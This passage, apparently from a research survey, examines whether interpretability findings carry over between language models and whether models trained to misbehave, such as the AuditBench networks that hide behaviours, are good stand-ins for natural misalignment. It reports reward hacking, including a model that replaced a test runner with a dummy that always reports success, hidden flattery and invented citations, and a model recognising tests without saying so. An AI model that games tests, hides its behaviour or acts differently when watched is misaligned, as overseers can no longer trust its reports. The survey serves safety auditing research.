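- Developmental: they form at about the same point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Relational: they work with the same kinds of other parts.
- Configurational: their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott thinks only the first is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. Agreement on the others makes the claim more convincing and more useful. For example, someone who wants to attach a monitor to a particular layer needs the circuit's position to carry over as well as its function.

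Induction heads carry over well in four of the five respects. They appear in networks of many sizes, form at a similar stage of training, tend to be at similar relative depths, and depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token.

### Heads that look back one token

Trott tested development and position on one of the simplest parts a transformer can have, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. The test used nine Pythia siblings at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, each network read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. Trott then gave each head a score for each sentence:

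score = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n−1)

Here A(i,j) is the share of attention that the head at token i gives to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, heads of this kind emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single curve to the highest-scoring head in every network, using only the training step as a predictor, and it accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger networks started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher scores.

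Networks that shared a recipe were much more consistent in when the head formed than in where it formed. At the smallest size, the head formed in layer 3 in some siblings and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the strongest heads showed only some tendency to be near the middle of the network.

The R² of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds because the scores are low at all the early checkpoints and high at all the late ones, so almost any curve that rises in the right place will fit well. All the networks also had the same basic design and training text, so their agreement is little evidence about networks from other developers. Trott measured where the heads attend, not whether the networks use the information there. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, because if findings didn't generalize here, they would be unlikely to generalize in harder cases.

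### The algorithm stays while the heads change

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* provides better evidence about function, because the researchers altered the networks as well as observing them. They followed the indirect-object circuit through Pythia's training. In the 160-million-parameter network, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the network kept completing the sentences about as well as before.

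The researchers wanted to know whether the network had changed its method along with its heads. For each step of the circuit, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating everything that could have fed into the same later step. A score near 100% means the step depends almost entirely on the expected heads. The last step, which copies the right name and suppresses the wrong one, scored above 70%, and the earlier steps generally scored above 50%. The scores stayed fairly stable when individual heads changed and were also high in larger networks, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

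Wang and colleagues had worked out this method in GPT-2 small, which a different developer trained on different text. The broad account therefore carried over between model families, but some details did not. In GPT-2 small, one group of heads lowers the probability of names that have already appeared, which works against the right answer. The same kind of head helps in Pythia, because there it mainly lowers the probability of the wrong name.

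Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger networks, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. An explanation that is short in a small network may therefore be much longer in a large one, even with the same method.

The study covered four tasks, all easy enough for small networks to solve, and traced the method through training in only one of them. The researchers think harder tasks, which networks could solve in more ways, might give different results.

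### Predicting a larger network's circuit

If a small and a large network use similar methods, researchers might be able to predict a circuit in the large one without searching for it from scratch. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They start with a list of scores, *s*, for how important each attention head and each block of neurons in the small network is to some task. They multiply *s* by a matrix, *W*, to predict a score for every part of the large network, then turn each predicted score into a number, *m*, between 0 and 1.

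To learn *W*, they run the large network on an ordinary prompt and on an altered one, for example with the names swapped. They then replace the activation of each part with a blend:

blend = *m* × (activation on the ordinary prompt) + (1 − *m*) × (activation on the altered prompt)

If the parts with a high *m* are the ones the task depends on, the network will answer as it does on the ordinary prompt. Training adjusts *W* to bring the two answers as close as possible. A penalty on the average *m* stops training from keeping every part.

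Shao and colleagues tested six tasks, including indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They ranked the large network's parts by predicted importance, kept different proportions of them, and measured how much of the network's performance returned. In the strictest test, they trained *W* on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. When they used a Llama network with 1 billion parameters to predict circuits in one with 3 billion, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, while circuits found directly in the larger network scored 0.38.

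The direct search was a weak competitor, however. On three of the six tasks it scored between 0.25 and 0.28, when an untrained *W* already scored 0.25. The multiple-choice task is more informative because the direct search worked well there in most of the larger networks:

| Small → large network | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
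| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The last column counts only the improvement over an untrained *W*. Shao and colleagues divide one score by the other, which gives 28–33% for the Qwen pairs and makes the transfer look much better. The predicted scores also come from the best-scoring of several ways of training *W*, and this task has only 50 test questions.

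A difference in size can't fully explain the poor results, because the two smallest Qwen networks have almost the same number of heads and neuron blocks (360 and 364). Llama may have had an advantage because Meta made its networks with 1 and 3 billion parameters by cutting down the one with 8 billion and training them further, partly on larger networks' predictions.

When Shao and colleagues matched each layer of the small network to the layers of the large one nearest in relative depth, the predictions were no better on any task than with an untrained *W*. This fits Trott's finding that position carries over poorly.

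All of these transfers were within a family, so they don't show whether a Llama circuit can predict one in Qwen. The method also requires running the large network and altering its activations thousands of times. It could save work on a large open-weight network, but outsiders can't use it on a closed system.

### Features, probes and steering directions

Researchers comparing features across networks must first account for differences between the dictionaries, the sets of features that sparse autoencoders learn. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% were shared. If two dictionaries for a single network differ this much, failing to find one network's feature in another network's dictionary is weak evidence that the networks themselves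 differ.

A steering direction is a pattern of activity that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more cheerful. Researchers usually can't use a direction from one network in another unchanged, because the two lists of activations may have different lengths and the same position means something different in each. In 2025 Youcheng Huang and colleagues learned linear maps between pairs of networks and used them to translate steering directions. The translated directions worked, and some from smaller networks could steer larger ones. The maps also worked for concepts not used to learn them. This is good evidence that different networks arrange many concepts in a similar way, though learning a map requires activations from both networks.

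Researchers who know a concept's direction must still choose which layer to change. In *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, a blog post about experiments on 28 networks from 8 families, Henry (2026) compared two choices of layer for 17 concepts, such as negation and deception. One was the layer where the concept stands out most clearly, and the other was slightly later, where the concept's direction stops changing from layer to layer. Removing the concept at the later layer did more damage in 304 of 442 cases.

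The later point was better in 73.7% of cases in networks with ordinary multi-head attention, 63.9% in those with grouped-query attention, and 44.1% in Gemma. A researcher who learned from GPT-2 to prefer the later point would therefore be wrong more often than right on Gemma. One person did this work. In Henry's example, the damage is to how well GPT-2 XL separates negation from its opposite inside the network, and this might not change its answers.

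### Similar activations, different reasoning?

Another approach is to compare the activations of whole layers, without identifying features or circuits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether networks that represent a problem similarly also solve it similarly. The study used 16 networks from 8 families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

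They used a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, they made a table with a row for each problem and a column for each number in the activations at the problem's last token, and subtracted the average from each column. If *X* and *Y* are the tables for two networks,

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. CKA is 1 if both networks treat the same problems as similar and the same ones as different, even if they use different numbers to do it. A score of 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

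Usama and Chang divided each network into layers before and after a "decision". Among the 14 smaller networks, the average similarity between pairs was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, and 89 of the 91 pairs showed a large drop. They conclude that networks read problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. If so, findings about early layers should carry over between families, while findings about reasoning in the later layers mostly should not.

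The evidence for this is weaker than the two numbers make it look. Usama and Chang put the boundary at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the network would answer correctly, but the network's answer may not be fixed by that layer. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the boundary.

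Untrained networks, with random weights, had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. This is a more serious problem because it means that high similarity doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang suggest that transformers start out alike because of their shared design, and that training makes them less alike.

Part of the untrained score may come from the measure itself. When a network has many more numbers per problem than there are problems, random numbers make every problem look almost unrelated to every other. Two such networks then look alike because they share this pattern. For pure noise with *n* problems and *p* numbers per problem in each network, CKA is about 1/(1 + *n*/*p*). Several of these networks have 4,096 numbers per problem, so 800 problems would give about 0.84 even if the networks had nothing in common. The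 effect is probably smaller in trained networks, where a few directions usually account for much of the variation.

Usama and Chang also used a second measure, which checks whether each problem has the same closest neighbours in both networks. Noise would score near zero on it, but the untrained networks still scored higher than the trained ones, 0.592 to 0.435. So the untrained networks may really be more alike, perhaps because even a random network gives similar activations to problems that share many words.

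The probes didn't transfer convincingly either. A probe trained to predict whether one network's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another network, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Most of the networks also have activations of different lengths, and the method description doesn't explain how a probe built for one could work on another. When Usama and Chang removed the directions the probes relied on, only 1.5–5.5% of the answers changed, so the networks hardly seem to use that information.

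They then zeroed individual attention heads. Zeroing the most important head changed 43–63% of the answers in four networks that they labelled multi-head, but 20% in two that they labelled grouped-query. They warn that findings from older networks with multi-head attention may not transfer to newer ones. But according to the published configurations, only one of the four, SmolLM2-1.7B, has multi-head attention. The two Qwen networks have grouped-query attention, and in the first-generation Gemma 2B all the heads share one set of keys and values. The highest and lowest figures therefore both come from networks with grouped-query attention, so the experiment is no evidence that the attention design caused the difference.

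This study doesn't establish that networks differ more in how they reason than in how they read, though they may well. A better test would change a supposed reasoning step in two networks and check whether their answers change in the same way.

### Do other networks have readable neurons?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and what counts as a single job.

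Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition, the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost unreadable, which helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, many researchers mistook a fault in their reference network for a general property of neural networks.

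The new claim rests on a small number of networks too. Cammarata reports similar results in networks with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. In that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations, the network's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model could use to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activated a neuron from random text.

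In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the sparsity figures come from a single network. To test how general they are, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open networks need if their error may rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense networks, larger networks needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest network to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so researchers would have far more neurons to read in a large network. The general claim that a network needs only a small share of its neurons holds better in large networks than in small ones, but the figure of 7.8% does not hold for Gemma.

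Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reported results that seem to support Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looked at what neurons add to a network's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

Cammarata asked whether a neuron has one main job across all the texts that activate it, while Shone and Dunlap asked whether it does two unrelated jobs at the same moment. One neuron they examined in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does only one job each time, so it passes their test. Whether it has one main job in Cammarata's sense depends on whether producing "John" counts as one job. The two results support the same general conclusion in networks from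 different companies, but they answer different questions, so neither confirms the other's percentage.

Even if neurons are readable in every network, researchers would still have to read them afresh in each new one.

### The largest networks and closed systems

Shao and colleagues note that most searches for circuits have used networks with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a closed network with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Methods developed on small networks still identified the attention heads responsible. But the researchers' explanation of those heads was only partly right when they replaced A, B, C and D with random labels.

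Some findings from closed models have been reproduced in open ones. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas and then using that to reach Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B and found an analogous circuit, in which small groups of neurons represent the state. This is valuable evidence that findings can carry over, because the two models come from different companies and were studied with different methods, though it covers only one kind of question.

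Anthropic's newer methods have also spread to open networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies the concepts that a network is ready to put into words at each point. The paper uses it to argue that language models keep a small set of such concepts available for flexible reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. Neuronpedia now offers lenses for 36 open networks, up to a Llama with 70 billion parameters. Its team found that swapping one concept for another in smaller networks required changes to fewer layers and was easy to overdo. So the tool works in other networks, but the settings need adjusting. Whether those networks are organised as Gurnee and colleagues describe is a separate question.

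Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested another method on three closed networks, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of each network to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three. Anthropic used them to audit Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the network's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

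A version for a small, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen network described simple concepts reasonably well, but Neuronpedia's team could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as a network planning ahead when it writes poetry. Either the small network doesn't plan ahead or the descriptions are too crude to show that it does. Failures to reproduce a finding in a small network are often ambiguous in this way.

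None of these studies used an open network to predict something about a current frontier system and then checked the prediction there. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) similarly complains that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's neuron methods work on closed networks, but expects at least some of them to.

| What researchers tried to carry over | Between which networks | Result | Evidence |
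|---|---|---|---|
| When previous-token heads form | 36 Pythia networks of four sizes | Carried over well | Attention patterns, without ablation (Trott) |
| Where those heads form | The same networks | Carried over poorly | Attention patterns, without ablation (Trott) |
| How a network finds the indirect object | GPT-2 small to Pythia, and across Pythia sizes | The broad method carried over, but not the individual heads or the effect of one group | Ablation, on one simple task (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*) |
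| Which parts matter for multiple-choice questions | Within Llama and within Qwen | Good from Llama 1B to 3B, weak otherwise | Altered activations, with 50 test questions (Shao and colleagues) |
| The best layer for removing a concept | Eight families | Usually carried over, but not to Gemma | Ablation by one researcher (Henry) |
| How activations represent problems | 14 networks from eight families | Unclear, because untrained networks score higher | Similarity scores (Usama and Chang) |
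| A few neurons doing most of the work | 23 open networks | The general pattern carried over, but not the exact share | Removal of weak activations (inneratom-ai) |
| Working out a capital by way of the state | Claude 3.5 Haiku to Llama 3.1 8B | Carried over | One repeated case study (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) |
| Describing activations in words | Three Claude networks and a small Qwen | The method carried over, but signs of planning in poetry did not appear in Qwen | Audits and informal tests (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues; Neuronpedia) |

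## Can a network trained to misbehave stand in for one that was not?

Researchers can check whether a finding carries over to a second network only if they have that network to examine. Safety researchers often don't, because the behaviour they worry about is rare in current systems or hasn't appeared yet. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran into this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. Biologists who study mice can also examine people, but Golechha and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what a dangerous future system will look like.

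Many researchers train a network to misbehave and then study it. Because they know which trait they planted, they can also score a tool by whether it finds it.

### What is the network for?

The safety researcher Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes three purposes for such networks, and they support different conclusions.

Researchers build *worst-case* networks to be harder to make safe than a real system would be. Anthropic, for example, trained sleeper agents to test whether safety training could remove a deliberately planted behaviour. If a safety measure works on a worst-case network, it will probably work on a real system too, provided there is good reason to think the real system is easier to make safe.

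*Natural* networks come from realistic training with one plausible change, such as rewarding a network when its written reasoning looks good to a monitor. Researchers choose the training but not the trait, so these are not strictly planted-trait networks. If the network misbehaves, researchers learn that this kind of training can cause misbehaviour, but good behaviour doesn't rule that out, because a slightly different version of the training might still cause it.

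Researchers make a *constructed* network by training it directly for the property they want to study, such as scheming to reach a hidden goal. No company would train a product that way, but researchers hope the network will behave as a real system with that property would. Ward suggests building several in independent ways, because a behaviour that appears in all of them is more likely to appear in a real system.

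### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 networks for testing how well auditors can find hidden behaviour, where earlier work had produced only a handful. All are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours. For instance, one gives people from Anthropic nothing but positive feedback, and another invents citations when asked about AI safety.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of the network for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that describe it, then gave the network milder or stricter training against revealing it when asked. An auditor can therefore see whether a tool's success depends on the behaviour or on the training.

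The auditor in the tests was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the network and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any was right, which is a generous standard. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many varied openings for the network to continue.

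The training made a large difference to the agent's success rate. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that use the network's activations raised success on the easiest version from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on networks with the stricter training they did slightly worse than chat alone.

Ward counts AuditBench among the worst-case sets, but it is doubtful that its networks are harder to audit than a real system. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the networks may be easier to audit. Their reason is that concentrated training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. They also did not make the four versions show a behaviour equally often, so some may be easier to audit because they misbehave more often.

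### One trait, planted seven ways

A trait that appears in nine answers out of ten is easier to find than one that appears in three, however the network acquired it. Researchers who want to measure how training affects how easy a trait is to find therefore have to compare networks that show it equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 networks based on two small ones, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

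Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes (such as adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They planted each trait in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. In the five OLMo submarine networks in the main comparison, submarines came up in 75–81% of answers to military questions, compared with 21% before the training. They also checked whether a language model could easily guess the trait from ordinary answers, and left out the submarine networks trained on documents because it could.

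Six of the seven methods further train a finished assistant. The seventh introduces the trait during the assistant's original training and affects less than 2.5% of the data. This was possible because the OLMo training data is public.

Szablewski and colleagues compared four interpretability methods:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words
- steering, which here adds the change that planting made in the activations, to see whether it brings the trait out
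- the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into probabilities for tokens
- the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for differences between layers.

The scores depended heavily on how the network had acquired the trait. The logit lens score was the total probability of tokens related to the trait. In the last layer of the five submarine networks, it ranged from 0.034 to 0.687, a factor of 20. The network with the lowest score mentioned submarines slightly more often than the one with the highest (80.5% against 75.2%).

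The ranking of the networks also changed between layers. The network that scored highest in the last layer scored lowest in the layer before it, at 0.003. A researcher who tested only that network could have called the logit lens excellent or useless, depending on which of the two layers they looked at.

Chance differences in training probably don't explain the spread in scores. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake networks with the data in a different order, the scores hardly changed. But the cake trait was hard to detect with any method, so its scores had little room to vary.

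Activation oracles and steering usually did worst, or nearly worst, on the networks that had learned the trait during their original assistant training. This suggests that traits added afterwards may be unrealistically easy to find. It is still weak evidence about natural traits, because these networks also learned the trait from examples written to show it.

These scores also relied on a comparison with the network before the behaviour was planted. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the planted network alone, the score fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001. Many frontier systems have no earlier copy known to lack the behaviour, so an auditor may have to work without this comparison. Sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2 also did poorly on unrelated prompts, where only one of twelve Gemma networks scored above the level expected from noise.

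The networks were small and the traits harmless, so the spread may differ for deception in a large network. But the spread in these small networks is large enough that a good score on one planted-trait network is weak evidence of how well a method will do on another.

### Side effects

Two networks can share a trait, such as how often they mention submarines, and still differ in other ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared networks that had a planted trait with the originals on general knowledge, quality of conversation, and how natural their reasoning and activations were. They measured how natural the reasoning was by having a language model judge which of the two networks had written a solution to a maths problem.

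Wang and colleagues tested 80 networks from a published set called Pando, in which a small Gemma network follows a hidden rule to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. Conversation quality was 85.7% of the original network's. Naturalness of reasoning was 46.7%, where 100% would mean that the judge could not tell the networks apart. Pando's makers had trained the networks to reply with a single yes or no, and when Wang and colleagues asked one to explain its decision, it gave no explanation. That training, rather than skilled concealment, would make the rule hard for an auditor to find.

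Such damage may also make interpretability tools look worse than they would on a healthy network. Across 19 of the networks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

There is no simple way to correct for the damage done by training a network to misbehave. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in a Llama network that answers medical questions. The Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in networks with better medical accuracy when the bias was racial (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer in networks with better conversation when the bias was about gender (−0.40). These correlations don't establish that the damage caused the difference. Some of the damage seems avoidable, since averaging the trained weights with the original ones gave the best overall scores for all three biases tested.

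Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports broader problems, based on two or three weeks of exploratory work with three published sets of networks trained to misbehave, including AuditBench. Most of the networks still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but they followed instructions less reliably than before that training. Nearly all also became much less consistent in their preferences between outcomes.

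Some of the failures were easy to see. Qwen3 14B normally writes its reasoning in a marked section before it answers. A version from AuditBench, trained to defer to users, did this correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Other versions repeated their training documents for no reason. Those documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When Arcadia Alignment asked one network what had inspired an author to write a book, it answered that it was PRISM-4 and its habit of praising people. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 texts, and in a sample of these references, 41% were unrelated to the prompt.

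An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, which probably explains the broken sections, and that its main results came from Llama. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, since nobody should expect a network trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions as well as before. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the leaked documents, which are a more serious problem for a test of auditing. Independent researchers reported in the same discussion that a tool that searches for such leaks had found 73% of the behaviours in AuditBench, more than any other tool so far. A system that had developed the behaviour by itself would have no documents about it to leak.

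### Do planted traits at least rank the methods?

Someone might defend planted traits by arguing that the better method still scores higher, even though the scores themselves are too high or too low. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier.

AuditBench gives only limited support for using a network trained to misbehave as a stand-in for one that was not. Tools that use activations beat plain chat on the easiest networks but lost to it on those with stricter training, so the ranking changed with the training. Much of the best tool's lead came from networks trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the milder training. This tool has the network continue a text, which is close to what those networks had been trained to do. Its lead would have been much smaller if AuditBench had contained only networks trained on conversations.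 *The Model Organism Lottery* can't settle the question, because its methods are scored in different units.

Planted traits are better at exposing failures in auditing tools. In AuditBench, one tool pushed the network's activations towards honesty. This lowered the auditing agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the network often falsely reported faults and the agent wasted time on them. A developer would want to know that before using the tool on a real system.

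Finding a planted trait is reassuring about real systems if the trait was at least as hard to find as a real one, while failing to find it is worrying if it was at least as easy. The leaked documents, the readable traces of concentrated training and the results for traits added afterwards all suggest that planted traits are often easier to find, so failures should usually carry over to real systems better than successes. Failures caused by damage to the network are an exception, but researchers can guard against them by testing its general abilities first.

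### When nobody plants the trait

Researchers can compare planted and natural misbehaviour by studying reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating on the task. Many studies have prompted or trained networks to do it, but *Steering RL Training* points out that it often appears without such encouragement.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that networks that learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated ways. Outsiders had neither the tasks nor Claude's weights, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open networks, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In one version they described the possible cheats in the prompt and asked the network not to use them. In another they first trained the network on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats.

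Most networks learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the Olmo networks trained on documents, the overall rate of misbehaviour was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of that came from one test of whether the network would frame a colleague, where the rate was 15–65%. In two of the four networks, the documents had increased misbehaviour before any cheating was rewarded. Golechha and colleagues had meant the documents only to supply knowledge, so even a light form of planting can change more than researchers intend.

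In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, without using such documents, for passing coding tests that could be cheated. Both networks found ways to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Yet neither network behaved noticeably worse in tests of sabotage, help for malicious users and similar behaviour. Both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov instead trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, following an earlier study of insecure code.

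Anyone who had seen only the second experiment would have expected much wider misbehaviour in the first. But the experiments differed in which behaviour the networks learned as well as how they learned it, and Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their reward training may have been too weak or too varied to produce a general change of character. The result is a reason to be cautious about planted traits, but it doesn't show how misleading they are.

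Planted beliefs may also have less influence than researchers intend. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes networks trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This training did not protect the networks from wider misalignment once they learned to cheat.

Training a network on examples of misbehaviour can be realistic, however. *Countdown-Code* reports that networks learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their example answers contained it, and that later reward training made it worse. A developer could easily let that much through by accident. In AuditBench, half of the example conversations showed the planted behaviour. That high share may set it apart from real training more than the use of examples does.

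### What would a direct comparison need?

None of these studies compared a planted trait with a natural one while keeping everything else the same. To do that, researchers would need:

- two copies of the same starting network, one that picks up the behaviour in realistic training and one in which they plant it
- the same behaviour in both, at about the same rate and in the same situations
- a control for each copy that gets similar training without the behaviour
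- several seeds, and tests of general ability to rule out damage
- auditors who don't know which copy is which.

Olmo 3 7B would be a sensible place to start. Its original training is public, and Golechha and colleagues have trained versions of it that learned to cheat, along with controls trained with the loopholes closed. Another group could plant the same cheating in a fresh copy and run AuditBench's tools on both models. If the tools ranked in the same order on each, their ranking on planted traits would be much easier to trust.

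Comparing a network trained to misbehave with one that developed the same behaviour on its own would settle the question for reward hacking, which researchers can recognize by looking at what the network did to the tests. The comparison would be much harder for a behaviour that a system shows only when nobody is checking. Researchers can plant such a behaviour, but they would need a method that detects it before they could find a natural example.

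## How should a claim about a frontier system be argued?

Suppose that researchers have found something in a small open network and a company wants to rely on it in a closed system. The researchers can't look inside the closed system, so they need an argument that the finding carries over. The record so far, in biology and in networks, suggests this procedure:

1. State the finding, the target (the phenomenon it concerns) and the scope (the systems it should cover).
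2. Say in what respect the networks should be alike.
3. List the differences that could break the claim.
4. Test the claim first where a break is most likely.
5. Predict the result in a larger network before looking inside it.
6. Report failures along with successes.
7. State what people may use the claim for.

### A probe for recognizing tests

The following example is an illustration. The research group, the company and their results are fictional, but the published studies are real.

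A group trains a probe on Olmo 3 7B to tell from the network's activations whether a prompt comes from a safety test or from ordinary use. On new prompts, the probe scores 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company would like such a probe for its closed system, because a system that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, calls for tests with "external validity", meaning that the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses external validity and models' recognition of tests under one heading.

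The group could make a claim that others can check, such as "In chat assistants based on transformers, our recipe produces a probe that separates safety tests from ordinary requests with a score of at least 0.70 on new prompts," even if it might be tempted to write that language models know when someone is testing them.

Stating the target exactly also shows that the group's labels record which prompts came from tests, while the company wants to know which prompts its system treats as tests. The two can differ because a network could represent that a prompt came from a test without that information affecting its output.

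As Sartori advises, the group also has to say exactly what it is carrying over. The group can't copy the probe unchanged. It could translate the probe with a learned map or give the company the recipe for training a new one, and it claims only that the recipe works.

In Trott's terms, this is a claim about function. The group should not claim that the signal is in the same place, because the best layer can be closer to the start in larger networks, as it was in Manek's tests. The recipe therefore has to search every layer.

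### Is the finding sound in the first network?

If the group is wrong about Olmo, it has nothing to carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, recommends judging an explanation of a network in five respects:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the parts that a method marks as important have that much effect when someone changes them.
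- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour those parts account for.
- **Stability:** whether the result survives a new random seed, other reasonable settings or a paraphrased prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict what the network will do or correct its errors.

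The survey gives formulas for each. For example, if M measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour,

necessity = 1 − (M after ablation / M in the intact network)

Suppose Olmo refuses 90% of harmful requests in obvious tests and 70% in prompts that look like ordinary use, a gap of 20 percentage points. When the group removes the probe's direction from the activations, the gap shrinks to 15 points. The necessity is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25, so three quarters of the gap remains without this signal. The group should also remove random directions, to check whether any damage of this size would shrink the gap as much.

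Barez and colleagues also recommend checking probes with a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If that probe does nearly as well as the one trained on the real labels, this kind of probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything, and the original probe's score is little evidence about the network.

They also want researchers to state how much of a network they examined. A team that looked only at the most important 10% of parts and connections should say it found no deception circuit among those, not that none exists.

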